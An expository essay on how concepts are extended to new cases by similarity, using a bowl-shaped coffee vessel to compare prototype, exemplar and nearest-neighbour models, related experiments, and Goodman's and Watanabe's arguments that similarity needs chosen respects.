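# Extending concepts by similarity to learned cases, and which similarities count

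## Learning a concept from examples and applying it to a new case

People learn most of their concepts from examples. A child hears "dog" applied to the neighbour's spaniel, a terrier in the park and a drawing in a book, and soon she applies it to animals nobody has named for her. Psychologists such as Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, distinguish the concept, which is an idea somebody has, from the category, which is the set of things in the world that belong under it. The examples give the child only a few named members of the category, so she has to extend the concept to the rest herself. No two dogs are exactly alike, so applying the concept to a new dog means treating it as "relevantly similar" to the old ones, in the words of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Most of the difficulty is in working out which similarities are relevant.

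An older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls the "classical theory", is that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor applies it by checking whether a person is unmarried and a man. On the similarity view, the learner has no such list and compares the new case with cases she already knows.

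### Six vessels and a seventh

Suppose someone shows a learner three cups (a coffee cup, a teacup and a child's milk cup) and three bowls (a cereal bowl, a rice bowl and a salad bowl), and tells her which are cups and which are bowls. The cups are narrow, have handles and hold things people drink, while the bowls are wide, have no handles and hold things people eat. Each of the six is a paradigm case, an example that clearly falls under the concept and from which she learned it.

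Now she sees a wide, handleless vessel that people drink coffee from. It is shaped like a bowl but used like a cup. Is it a cup or a bowl?

Food Republic's *The Whimsical Way The French Drink Their Coffee* describes such a vessel, which the French use for breakfast coffee and which is wide enough to dip a croissant in. The French call it a bowl, but a learner who has never heard them do so can't use that name to classify it.

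Her hesitation is not unusual. In the early 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls and asked them to name each one. According to *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), they named the typical vessels consistently but disagreed widely about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. In a 1978 experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg, cited by Goldstone and colleagues, the same people gave surprisingly inconsistent answers when asked the same questions about category membership at different times. Competent speakers, who presumably all learned "cup" and "bowl" from fairly ordinary cups and bowls, therefore do not extend the words in the same way. This doesn't prove that the intermediate vessels have no correct name, since a question can have a correct answer even if half the people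 asked get it wrong.

Children may start out less hesitant than adults. *Cups and glasses* (2008), a study of how children learn such words, began from the hypothesis that they first draw a sharp line using one or two perceptual factors and learn only later that the boundary is vague.

### How many ways there are to go on

It is easy to underestimate how little six examples rule out. Describe every vessel by just two facts, whether it is narrow or wide and whether people drink or eat from it, and suppose that every vessel must get one of the two names. That makes four kinds of vessel. The learner has seen two of the four, so four different rules agree with everything she has been taught:

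| Rule | Narrow, for drinking (the known cups) | Wide, for eating (the known bowls) | Wide, for drinking (the coffee vessel) | Narrow, for eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cup | bowl | bowl | cup |
| Go by use | cup | bowl | cup | bowl |
| Cup if it is narrow or for drinking | cup | bowl | cup | cup |
| Cup only if it is narrow and for drinking | cup | bowl | bowl | bowl |

Two of the rules make the coffee vessel a cup and two make it a bowl.

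Describing the vessels with more facts leaves even more rules that fit her examples. If the handle is added as a third fact, there are eight kinds of vessel, of which she has still seen only two, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 kinds. Even if her six examples all differed from one another, she would have no example of the other 1,018 kinds, and 2¹⁰¹⁸ rules would fit, a number with 307 digits. Each example of a new kind only halves the number of rules, so she gets down to a single rule only when she has seen every kind and has no new kind left to judge.

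Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a similar problem with mangoes. A buyer at the Groningen market wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each mango is then a point in a square, and each rule for picking good mangoes marks out part of that square. However many mangoes the buyer has tasted, any number of rules get all of those right and disagree about the rest. So the buyer, like any learner, needs an inductive bias, the machine-learning term for a restriction to some of the possible rules or a preference among them. One such bias is to consider only rules that draw a single straight line across the square and call everything on one side good. The need for a bias doesn't settle how good a given one is for mangoes, or how far more mangoes could correct it.

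The mangoes are a thought experiment, but there is a real experiment with neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs match the examples. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks of the same design, each from a different random starting point, on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, ships and so on). In one condition the photographs kept their true labels. In another, every training photograph got a random label, the same one for all 20 networks. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, so they agreed about the photographs they had trained on. As this training went on, they grew more confident about new photographs but disagreed with each other more. Across different starting points, the labels they gave a new photograph were spread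 evenly over the ten classes.

Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little, even on new photographs. The 20 networks shared a design and a training method as well as a set of photographs, and any of these could have contributed to the agreement, so the experiment does not quite establish that good examples determine how to label new cases and bad ones do not. The results with random labels show more firmly that the networks were not all copying the label of the closest training photograph by some common measure of closeness. As Attri and Guth point out, networks doing that would have agreed on new photographs, and these did not.

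### Going by what is most similar

Copying the label of the closest known case, now called the nearest-neighbour rule, is a very old idea. Pelillo (2014), in *Alhazen and the nearest neighbor rule*, found a clear statement of it in a treatise on vision by Alhazen (Ibn al-Haytham, 965–1040), a scholar of optics in the Islamic golden age. Alhazen wrote that when someone sees an object, the faculty of discrimination at once looks for its counterpart among the forms that persist in the imagination, and perceives what kind of thing the object is when it finds a similar form (the pattern-recognition site 37steps reprints the main passages in translation). Computer scientists have since produced a family of methods that give a new case the response learned for similar old ones.

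In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Essays and treatises*, "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." Yet he noted that although nothing is so alike as eggs, nobody expects all of them to taste the same. If reason drew the conclusion from likeness, he argued, it could draw it from one case as well as from a hundred, but people come to rely on such a conclusion only after long and uniform experience. The example also shows a risk of judging by similarity, because the eggs are alike in appearance and the question was about taste.

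So the learner with the coffee vessel has to be more explicit than "go with what is most similar", and three terms help her do that. A respect is a property or dimension in which she compares two things, such as shape or use. A weight is how much a respect counts in the comparison. A similarity function is a rule that gives any two cases a number for how alike they are.

Here is about the simplest similarity function there is. Take two respects, shape and use, and give them weights that add up to 1. For any two vessels, add up the weights of the respects in which they match:

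similarity(x, y) = w(shape) × match in shape + w(use) × match in use

where a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. The coffee vessel matches each of the three bowls in shape only, so its similarity to each bowl is w(shape). It matches each of the three cups in use only, so its similarity to each cup is w(use). Give shape a weight of 0.7 and use a weight of 0.3, and the vessel is a bowl. Swap the weights and it is a cup. At 0.5 each there is a tie.

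With this function, she can't tell from her six examples which weights are right. Whatever the weights, each known cup has a similarity of 1 to the other cups and 0 to the bowls, and each known bowl has a similarity of 1 to the other bowls and 0 to the cups, so every setting of the weights sorts the known vessels perfectly.

According to 37steps, the choice of examples and distance measure fully determines how the nearest-neighbour rule classifies every new case, and the user supplies the measure.

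### The choices in the procedure

Judging a new case by similarity therefore involves several choices. In *Models of Categorization*, Wills breaks psychologists' mathematical models of this process into parts that correspond fairly closely to the first four choices in the list below. Those models mostly concern adults sorting abstract shapes, where prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. A person deciding whether something is a cup may also use what they know about coffee and why cups have handles. The fifth choice arises when the learner judges further cases.

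1. What to store. The learner can remember all six vessels one by one, as exemplar models assume, or boil them down to one typical cup and one typical bowl, as prototype models assume. Alhazen's perceiver keeps both the particular forms and a "universal form" of the kind.

2. Which respects to compare. Shape and use are only two of many. She could also compare colour, price, material or the shelf where the vessel stands, and if the American philosopher Nelson Goodman was right that things are only ever similar in some respect, she cannot skip this step. How finely she divides the respects matters too. If she splits shape into width and handle and gives width, handle and use a third each, the tie at equal weights disappears and the bowls win by two thirds to one third, though nothing about the vessel has changed. Often a learner has to discover the respects in the first place. The Open Encyclopedia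 of Cognitive Science gives the example of a child who at first sees the letter M as an arrangement of vertical and diagonal lines, and sees a single object once she can read well.

3. What weights to give them. The coffee vessel changes its name when use comes to outweigh shape.

4. How to combine them. Adding is one option. If she multiplied the matches instead, a single mismatch would bring the result to zero, and the coffee vessel would be like nothing she knows. She also has to combine her comparisons with several stored cases, perhaps by summing them or by taking only the closest, and then turn the result into a verdict. Wills gives the example of a model that ends up with 0.87 for one category and 0.42 for another. It still needs a rule for getting from those two numbers to a name, and the rule might pick the higher number every time or merely more often.

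5. Whether to store the verdict as a new example. Suppose she calls the coffee vessel a bowl and remembers it as one. The next vessel for coffee, perhaps a somewhat narrower one, now has a bowl that it resembles in use. If she forgets the verdict, she judges that next vessel by the original six alone.

The learned cases might settle these five choices, or the judge (the person or program giving the verdict) might bring them to the task. The answer may differ from choice to choice. For example, the cases might be good at teaching weights but useless for deciding whether to store a verdict. Psychologists have a related dispute, which Goldstone and colleagues call a foundational controversy, about whether categories in the world shape people's concepts or people's concepts determine how they divide up the world.

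Whether the examples determine which similarities count matters in practice when two people disagree. Suppose two learners have seen the same six vessels, and one calls the coffee vessel a cup while the other calls it a bowl. If the six vessels determine which similarities count, at least one learner has made a mistake and could in principle find it by examining the vessels more carefully. But if the learners brought those choices with them, looking again won't help, and they would do better to discuss what they want the words for.

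## Choosing what to store: an average, every example, or the nearest one

The two learners who disagree about the coffee vessel might differ only in what they remember. Suppose they compare vessels in the same respects and give those respects the same weights, but one remembers what cups and bowls are like on average while the other remembers each of the six vessels. That can be enough for them to disagree about whether the coffee vessel is a cup or a bowl.

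Suppose each vessel has two invented scores from 0 to 10, the first for width and the second for how much people use it for drinking. The three cups are at (2, 9), (3, 8) and (4, 10), and the three bowls are at (8, 2), (9, 3) and (7, 7). The last is the cereal bowl, which scores fairly high for drinking because people drink the leftover milk. The coffee vessel is at (7, 9).

### The three rules

All three rules start from a distance between two vessels x and y:

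d(x, y) = Σ wₘ × |xₘ − yₘ|

In this formula, m is a dimension (width or use), xₘ and yₘ are the two vessels' scores on it, |xₘ − yₘ| is the size of the difference, and wₘ is the dimension's weight. Σ means a sum over all the dimensions. From here on, both weights are one half. Other weights would change every distance.

On the prototype model, the learner picks the category whose average is closer. The average cup is at (3, 9) and the average bowl at (8, 4), so the coffee vessel's distances are:

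- to the average cup: ½ × |7 − 3| + ½ × |9 − 9| = 2.0
- to the average bowl: ½ × |7 − 8| + ½ × |9 − 4| = 3.0

The coffee vessel is a cup.

The nearest-neighbour rule uses only the closest of the six vessels. The closest cup, at (4, 10), is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.0 away. The cereal bowl is closer, at ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.0, so the coffee vessel now counts as a bowl.

On the exemplar model, all six count, each in proportion to its similarity. The psychologists Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed the first influential version, which they called the context model. Robert Nosofsky later extended it to dimensions with more than two values, and the result is the generalized context model. It takes the distance d from above and adds two steps:

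s(x, y) = exp(−c × d(x, y))

P(cup | x) = (sum of s(x, y) over the stored cups) ÷ (sum of s(x, y) over all stored vessels)

The first step turns distance into similarity, s, which is 1 at distance 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The sensitivity, c, sets how fast it shrinks. P(cup | x) is the probability that the learner calls vessel x a cup. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, use a fuller version that raises each category's summed similarity to a power, γ, before dividing. The larger γ is, the more reliably the learner picks the category with the larger sum.

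For the coffee vessel, the numbers are:

| Stored vessel | Distance from the coffee vessel | Similarity at c = 1 | Similarity at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup (2, 9) | 2.5 | 0.0821 | 0.2865 |
| Cup (3, 8) | 2.5 | 0.0821 | 0.2865 |
| Cup (4, 10) | 2.0 | 0.1353 | 0.3679 |
| Bowl (8, 2) | 4.0 | 0.0183 | 0.1353 |
| Bowl (9, 3) | 4.0 | 0.0183 | 0.1353 |
| Bowl (7, 7) | 1.0 | 0.3679 | 0.6065 |

At c = 1, the similarities to the cups add up to 0.2995 and those to the bowls to 0.4045, so the exemplar model gives "cup" a probability of 0.2995 ÷ 0.7040, or about 0.43, and "bowl" is more likely. At c = 0.5, the sums are 0.941 and 0.877, and the probability of "cup" is about 0.52, which makes it slightly more likely than "bowl".

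### What the sensitivity does

When c is large, similarity drops so steeply with distance that only the closest example matters much. At c = 5 the probability of "cup" is below 1%, and the exemplar model is in effect the nearest-neighbour rule. When c is small, all six vessels affect the result, and "cup" is slightly more probable because the cups have the smaller average distance (2.33 against 3.0). "Cup" becomes the less probable category when c rises above about 0.64.

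In the prototype model, changing c can't do this. If the learner turns the vessel's distances to the two averages into similarities in the same way, she calls it a cup with probability 0.73 at c = 1 and 0.62 at c = 0.5. A lower c makes her less sure, but cup remains the more likely answer at any c above zero.

Sensitivity can also change over time. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting as an increase in the similarity between things that differ, because a blurred memory is easier to confuse with something else. In the generalized context model, this means a lower c. So a learner who leans towards "bowl" today could lean towards "cup" next week without having seen another vessel. This might partly explain why people answer the same question about category membership differently on different days.

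Nosofsky points out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that adding up the differences between two things and then taking the exponential gives the same result as calculating a similarity for each dimension and multiplying them. Multiplication was Medin and Schaffer's original rule. It means that a single big difference can make the overall similarity low. Their example was a mannequin, which is like a human being in many respects but which nobody takes for one. For the same reason, a few very close examples can outweigh many moderately close ones. The textbook chapter *Theories* gives the example of an animal that is nearly identical to two remembered dogs and shares three features out of six with each of 25 remembered possums. If each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.25, each possum contributes about 0.016 and all 25 together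 about 0.39, compared with almost 2 for the two dogs.

Medin and Schaffer suggest that she might not have to do all this adding, which people may seem unlikely to do in their heads. Suppose that the coffee vessel reminds her of one stored vessel and she copies its label. If each stored vessel's chance of coming to mind is proportional to its similarity to the coffee vessel, the probability of each label is exactly the same as with adding. At c = 1 she would think of the cereal bowl 52% of the time.

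### Whether the six vessels can choose the rule

All three rules used the same vessels, respects and weights, but one classified the coffee vessel as a cup, another classified it as a bowl, and the third left the two nearly tied. So even after a learner has settled what to compare and how much each comparison counts, the verdict still depends on the rule.

She might be able to choose a rule by hiding each known vessel in turn and checking whether each rule names it correctly from the other five. All three rules get the three cups and two of the bowls right. When she hides the cereal bowl, the nearest-neighbour rule wrongly classifies it as a cup, and so does the exemplar model at both values of c. The prototype model ties, because the bowl is 3.0 from each average. This gives the prototype model a very slight advantage, based on one unusual bowl.

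The same bowl is the only reason the rules classify the coffee vessel differently. Without it, the closest cup is 2.0 away, both remaining bowls are 4.0 away, and all three rules classify the vessel as a cup. The rules differ mainly in how much influence they give one unusual example.

A prototype model can store only the average of each category, or its spread as well. An average leaves out how varied a category is, as *Theories* points out. The bowls here are twice as spread out as the cups, with a mean distance from their own average of 1.33, compared with 0.67 for the cups. If the learner also remembers the spread and measures distance in units of it, the coffee vessel is 2.0 ÷ 0.67 = 3.0 units from the average cup and 3.0 ÷ 1.33 = 2.25 units from the average bowl, which makes it a bowl.

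### What people seem to store

If the examples don't determine the rule, people must bring one to the task, and psychologists have spent decades trying to find out which. Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with 32 people in each. They were arguing against a family of models, including prototype models, in which the learner adds up the evidence from each respect separately.

The second experiment used cards showing geometric forms that varied in colour, form, size and number, with two possible values for each. Each card can therefore be written as four digits. People learned to sort nine cards into two categories, guessing and then hearing the right answer:

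- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The typical A card would be 1111, which nobody saw during training. Card 1110 differs from it in one respect and card 1010 in two, so on a prototype model 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1010 is one step from two other A cards and from no B card, while 1110 is one step from one A card and two B cards. If people rely on stored examples, 1010 should be easier. People did learn it more easily, making an average of 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110.

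Medin and Schaffer then repeated the design with simple drawn faces. Only 14 of the 32 people learned to sort all nine correctly. The difference went the same way, but was statistically reliable only among those 14. All 14 also responded faster to the 1010 face when they later sorted the faces at speed.

This is decent evidence that nearby examples affect how hard something is to learn, but weaker evidence about how people extend a category to new cases. After training, people sorted all sixteen cards, including seven new ones, without being told the answers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.81 for the exemplar model and 0.79 for its rivals. With the faces, it was 0.92 and 0.89. These gaps are tiny, although the rival models needed an extra parameter for memory of individual cards to do that well.

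The first experiment does show an effect on new cards. Some of these cards differed from two A cards in only one respect, and from every B card in at least two. Their mirror images were as typical of B as the first kind were of A, but each differed in only one respect from one card of each category. People were readier to put the first kind in A than the second kind in B, as the exemplar model predicts. However, no weighted sum of the four respects could separate the two learned categories, and Medin and Schaffer themselves worried that people might add up evidence only when doing so can separate the categories.

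### Why good performance on averages proves little

The main evidence for prototypes had been that people are very good at classifying the average member of a category even if they have never seen it. In a 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, people learned to tell which of two clubs fictional individuals belonged to from the individuals' age, education and marital status. Afterwards they were most confident when classifying the typical member, whom they had never seen. But they most confidently recognised individuals who had appeared often in training. Other researchers concluded that people store both the examples and something more abstract.

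Nosofsky showed that an exemplar model with a single adjustable number produces both results. The typical member is close to many stored members of its own club and to few of the other's, so the model assigns it to the right club with probability 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the frequent examples. In his model, recognition depends on total similarity to everything stored, and it is higher for the frequent examples because people have stored them many times. The model's predictions had rank correlations with people's ratings of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

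In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) simulated the experiment with a different kind of model, which sorts examples into a tree of broader and narrower concepts, each with its own statistics. It too was most accurate on the typical members it had never seen, and its familiarity scores were close to people's ratings except for one club's typical member. So a learner who has stored only examples, or a tree of summaries, can look as if she has stored an average.

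### Photographs and rocks

Cards that vary in four two-valued respects are much simpler than photographs of cats and aeroplanes. For *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph got about 50 judgments, so the researchers could test whether a model predicted both the most common answer and how people's answers were divided.

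A model needs a description of each photograph before it can measure distances. Battleday and colleagues tried five, from raw pixels to the internal activity of neural networks trained to recognise objects. The description mattered much more than whether the model used averages or examples. With adjustable weights, prototype models did about as well as exemplar models under every description, although they compared each photograph with one average per category rather than a thousand examples. The best prototype model was slightly better at predicting people's second most common answer.

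This was surprising after decades of laboratory results favouring exemplars, and Battleday and colleagues traced it partly to the number of dimensions. The boundary between two averages is a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions, unless each category has its own spread. In simulations with few dimensions and complicated categories, flat boundaries were too crude, and exemplar models came to perform better as the number of examples grew. More dimensions allow more ways to separate categories with a flat surface, and in simulations with many dimensions and plenty of examples, the two models did equally well.

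The researchers acknowledge that the networks that supplied the best descriptions had learned to arrange photographs so that flat boundaries would separate the categories, which favours prototypes from the start. They reply that prototype models also did as well as exemplar models with raw pixels, which no network had arranged. But both kinds of model predicted people's answers poorly from raw pixels, so the tie is weak evidence about what people store. The researchers also couldn't know which cats and ships these people had seen in their lives.

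Nosofsky and colleagues avoided that last problem by using rocks, which most people know little about. They taught 67 people to sort pictures of igneous rocks into ten types, with nine examples of each, and tested them immediately and again a week later. The analysis leaves out the nine people who did not return. Some of the new test pictures showed other rocks of the same types. Others were copies of training pictures that the researchers had rotated, cropped and made lighter or darker. The copies, the new rocks and the training rocks were all about equally far from the average of their type.

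If people stored only averages, they should have done about equally well on the training rocks, the doctored copies and the ordinary new rocks. Instead, in both tests, they did best on the training rocks, next best on the copies and worst on the ordinary new rocks. Rote memory could explain the advantage for the training rocks but not the one for the copies, which people hadn't seen before. The exemplar model also fitted the detailed pattern of answers far better than the prototype model, though it underestimated how well people did on the ordinary new rocks.

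For newly learned categories, the rocks are better evidence than the photographs, because the rock experiment varied how close a picture was to one particular example while keeping its distance from the average roughly fixed. This doesn't show that someone who has seen thousands of cats still compares a new cat with each remembered one.

She might also store something between a single average and every example. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes SUSTAIN, a model from psychology in which a category is usually a few clusters of similar members. In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020), Singh, Peterson and colleagues varied the number of points a neural network stored per category from one, which makes it a prototype model, up to 5,000, one for every training photograph. They compared the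 network's uncertainty with the same half-million human judgments. In one network design, about ten points per category matched the judgments best, but in a second design, the best intermediate version did no better than a single average.

### Whether behaviour can tell the accounts apart

The rock experiment shows that behaviour can be evidence against a simple prototype model. Some other tests look equally good but do not separate the accounts at all. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) found this for a recent claim about language models.

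That claim came from Jian and Manning, who tracked which words the small language model GPT-2 predicted after various verbs during its training. Its predictions began to differ between verbs like "give" and "sell" and verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within each class. They took this as a sign that the model learns abstract classes first and how individual verbs differ later.

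Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that can't learn abstract classes. Each learner keeps a separate tally for each of 71 verbs, and nothing it records about one verb affects another. Its estimate of how likely a word is to follow a verb is

(count + k) ÷ (n + 1000k)

where count is how often it has seen that word after the verb, n is how many words it has seen after the verb in all, and 1,000 is the size of the vocabulary. The number k sets how cautious the learner is. Before it has seen anything, it gives every word a probability of 0.001. After a single sighting, a learner with k = 0.001 raises its estimate for that word to about 0.5, while a learner with k = 1 raises it only to 0.002.

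With k = 0.001, differences between single verbs showed up first in 99% of runs. With k = 1, differences between the classes came first in 70% of runs and differences between single verbs in 17%. The order changes because Jian and Manning's method detects the classes once verbs are closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are, but detects differences within a class only once the average distance passes a fixed threshold. A cautious learner keeps all its distances small for a long time, so it passes the first test early and the second one late.

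The result shows that the order in which distinctions appear is poor evidence about what a learner has stored. It doesn't show that every test of this kind must fail, because these learners are much simpler than the generalized context model. They never compare one verb with another and couldn't classify a new verb. GPT-2 may still learn classes first, as Houghton and Kapatsinski say.

They also doubt that the question is well defined for a neural network, which spreads what it learns over many shared parameters. Part of what a network learns about "give" is which words tend to follow it, and many of the same words follow "sell". So by learning about "give", the network has already learned some of what makes the two verbs a class, and it may not store the class separately.

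## Why a respect has to be named: Goodman's objection and the counting theorem

Before the learner could compare the coffee vessel with an average, with every stored example or with the nearest one, she had to decide what to compare, and she chose width and use. Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that without such a decision, there is no answer to the question of which known vessel the new one is most like overall. The essay discusses seven purposes for which philosophers had used similarity and which Goodman thought it couldn't serve. He calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".

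### Counting shared properties

The seventh stricture is the most general. Goodman considers how one might define similarity without mentioning any respect. If two things were similar whenever they shared at least one property, everything would be similar to everything else, because any two things share some property (the coffee vessel and the moon are both heavier than a feather). If they had to share all their properties, nothing would be similar to anything else, because no two things do. The obvious compromise is to count shared properties, so that the coffee vessel is more like a bowl than a cup if it shares more properties with the bowl.

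Before she can count properties, the learner has to know what one is. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so that to have the property is just to belong to the class. Imagine a world that contains only a teacup, a rice bowl and the coffee vessel. There are seven classes with at least one member:

- the teacup alone
- the rice bowl alone
- the coffee vessel alone
- the teacup and the rice bowl
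- the teacup and the coffee vessel
- the rice bowl and the coffee vessel
- all three

The coffee vessel and the teacup share two of these classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. The coffee vessel and the rice bowl also share two, as do the teacup and the rice bowl, so every pair gets the same score.

This happens in a world of any size. If there are n things, a class that contains two particular ones can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. In a world of seven vessels, every pair shares 32 of the 127 non-empty classes. In an infinite world, every pair shares infinitely many, so counting shared classes doesn't help there either.

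One could reasonably object that "being either this teacup or that coffee vessel" isn't a property in any ordinary sense. Goodman says in a footnote that his talk of properties is slang for a more careful statement about predicates, which are expressions such as "is narrow" that are true of some things and false of others. The physicist Satosi Watanabe worked out a predicate version of the argument that needs no arbitrary classes.

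### The ugly duckling theorem

Watanabe named his theorem after Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because, if similarity is measured by counting shared predicates, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson gives the full proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, and a version with two features fits on a page.

We can describe each vessel as either narrow or wide, and as for either drinking or eating. We then form every predicate we can from these descriptions with "and", "or" and "not", counting two predicates as one if they necessarily apply to the same things. The theorem is that any two vessels that differ in at least one feature have exactly four predicates in common.

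To prove it, we start with the four kinds of vessel that the two features make. Every predicate amounts to a list of the kinds it applies to. For example, "for drinking" lists the narrow and the wide vessels for drinking. Each kind is either on a predicate's list or off it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including one that applies to every vessel and one that applies to none. Two vessels of different kinds both satisfy a predicate exactly when both their kinds are on its list. Each of the other two kinds can be on or off the list, so the two vessels share 2² = 4 predicates, whichever two kinds they belong to.

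Here are the shared predicates for a typical cup, a typical bowl and the coffee vessel. "Matched" is short for "narrow and for drinking, or wide and for eating".

| Pair | What they have in common |
|---|---|
| Cup and coffee vessel | for drinking; for drinking or narrow; for drinking or wide; narrow or wide |
| Bowl and coffee vessel | wide; wide or for drinking; wide or for eating; narrow or wide |
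| Cup and bowl | matched; narrow or for eating; wide or for drinking; narrow or wide |

The cup and the bowl differ in both features, yet they share four predicates, as every other pair does. Another four predicates are true only of the first member of each pair, and four more only of the second. So if the degree of similarity is the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the two things, it is 4 ÷ 12, or one third, for every pair. Adding more features increases these counts, but the ratio is still one third.

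The four predicates true of the cup and false of the bowl are the four rules that fitted all the learner's examples at the outset and split evenly on whether the coffee vessel was a cup. Her examples left that question open for much the same reason that counting predicates makes the vessel equally similar to the cup and the bowl.

She could reject "matched" as a silly predicate and count only the two features she started with, which would bring back the tie she got by weighting shape and use equally. But that means choosing the respects, and a different choice gives a different verdict. Suppose she takes "matched or unmatched" and "for drinking or for eating" as her two basic features. She loses no information, because a wide vessel is either matched and for eating or unmatched and for drinking. The coffee vessel, which is unmatched and for drinking, then has one feature in common with the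 cups and none with the bowls. If she takes "matched or unmatched" and "narrow or wide" instead, it has one feature in common with the bowls and none with the cups.

### Leaving out the unnatural properties

"Matched" does seem a worse property than "wide", and the metaphysician David Lewis thought such differences were objective. In a passage Blumson quotes, Lewis agrees that if there is a property for every possible predicate, properties "do nothing to capture facts of resemblance". But he held that some properties are more natural than others, and that physics has a short list of the fundamental ones, such as the charges and masses of particles.

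Everyday things don't usually resemble each other in the respects on the short list. We don't call something a cup because of the charge of its particles, for example. The learner therefore also needs less fundamental properties, and a rule for which of them to admit.

Blumson shows that several plausible rules fail. One admits only properties that something actually has. This removes properties such as being faster than light, but no two things shared those anyway, so every pair still scores one third. Another admits only the most specific predicates, such as "narrow and for drinking". Each thing then has exactly one property, and two different things never share one, so every such pair scores zero.

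The theory of the Australian philosopher David Armstrong fails less obviously. Armstrong accepted "and" properties, provided something has them, but rejected "or" properties and negative ones. Suppose "narrow" and "for drinking" are both properties. Some cups have both, so "narrow and for drinking" is a property too. But being narrow is the same as being either narrow or both narrow and for drinking. That makes "narrow" an "or" property, which Armstrong rejected, unless "narrow" and "narrow and for drinking" are the same property. The same goes for "for drinking", so all three must be the same property. It follows that nothing has more than one property, and any two things that differ again have a similarity of zero.

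Armstrong's defenders might say that being able to restate "narrow" with an "or" doesn't make it an "or" property. Blumson's argument does depend on treating equivalent predicates as the same. Otherwise, two triangles would count as alike once for having three angles and again for having three sides.

Blumson doesn't claim to have ruled out every possible restriction. The arguments are against rules that try to pick the properties by their logical form. A hand-picked list of "narrow", "wide", "for drinking" and "for eating" does give different pairs different scores, but somebody has to write the list, and a learner who could do that would already know which respects to compare.

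### Giving properties different weights

The learner could give some properties more weight than others instead of excluding any. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman agrees that this is a better idea, but he objects that importance varies "with every shift of context and interest" and so can't support the fixed distinctions philosophers want.

His main example is luggage at an airport check-in. A spectator may notice its shape, size, colour, material or make. The pilot cares more about its weight, and the passenger about its destination and owner. Suppose the first bag is a black 10 kg suitcase going to Rome, the second is a black 30 kg suitcase going to Lima, and the third is a green 30 kg rucksack going to Rome. Each of the three possible pairs is then the most similar pair for somebody. The two suitcases are the most alike for the spectator, the second and third bags for the pilot,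 and the first and third for a passenger who wants to know what will arrive in Rome.

Goodman also describes three glasses. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. He would probably call the first two the most alike because both liquids are colourless, except that he is thirsty and can safely drink only the first and third.

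Some answers are better than others once the purpose is known. If Goodman wants a drink, the dyed water belongs with the plain water, and grouping the acid with the plain water would be a dangerous error. The examples count against overall similarity, a single ranking that is supposed to hold whatever anybody wants to know. In the case of the coffee vessel, the question "Is it a cup?" has no purpose as obvious as quenching thirst.

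Blumson is more hopeful about weights and tries to say something general about them. Each predicate gets a degree of peculiarity between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 minus that number. A predicate that is true of everything has a peculiarity of 1, so its weight is 0. Joining two incompatible predicates with "or" gives a predicate whose peculiarity is at least the sum of theirs. It can be greater than the sum because "yellow or purple" covers more varied things than "red or orange" does, even if all four colours are equally natural individually. As a result, "and" predicates never weigh less than their parts, and "or" predicates never weigh more.

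This does escape the theorem, because pairs can now have different scores. Whether it helps with the coffee vessel is another matter. Here are two sets of weights that both satisfy Blumson's conditions:

| Predicates | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Those true of one kind, such as "narrow and for drinking" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| For drinking; for eating | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Narrow; wide | 0.6 | 0.8 |
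| Matched; unmatched | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Those true of three kinds, such as "wide or for drinking" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Narrow or wide (true of everything) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total shared by coffee vessel and cup** | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **Total shared by coffee vessel and bowl** | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With the first set, the vessel is more like a cup, and with the second it is more like a bowl. Blumson's conditions therefore allow comparisons of similarity but don't determine which one the learner should make. Blumson deliberately leaves open whether the weights measure objective naturalness, as Lewis would say, or how important the properties are to somebody, as Goodman would.

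Quantities also pose an unsolved problem. A 2 kg weight should be more like a 3 kg weight than a 10 kg one, so some property that only the first two share, perhaps weighing between 1 and 4 kg, must add to their similarity. But infinitely many narrower ranges, such as 1 to 3.5 kg, also cover both and must add at least as much, so the total is infinite. Peter Gärdenfors, whom Blumson also quotes, saw no way of defining similarity as a number of shared properties.

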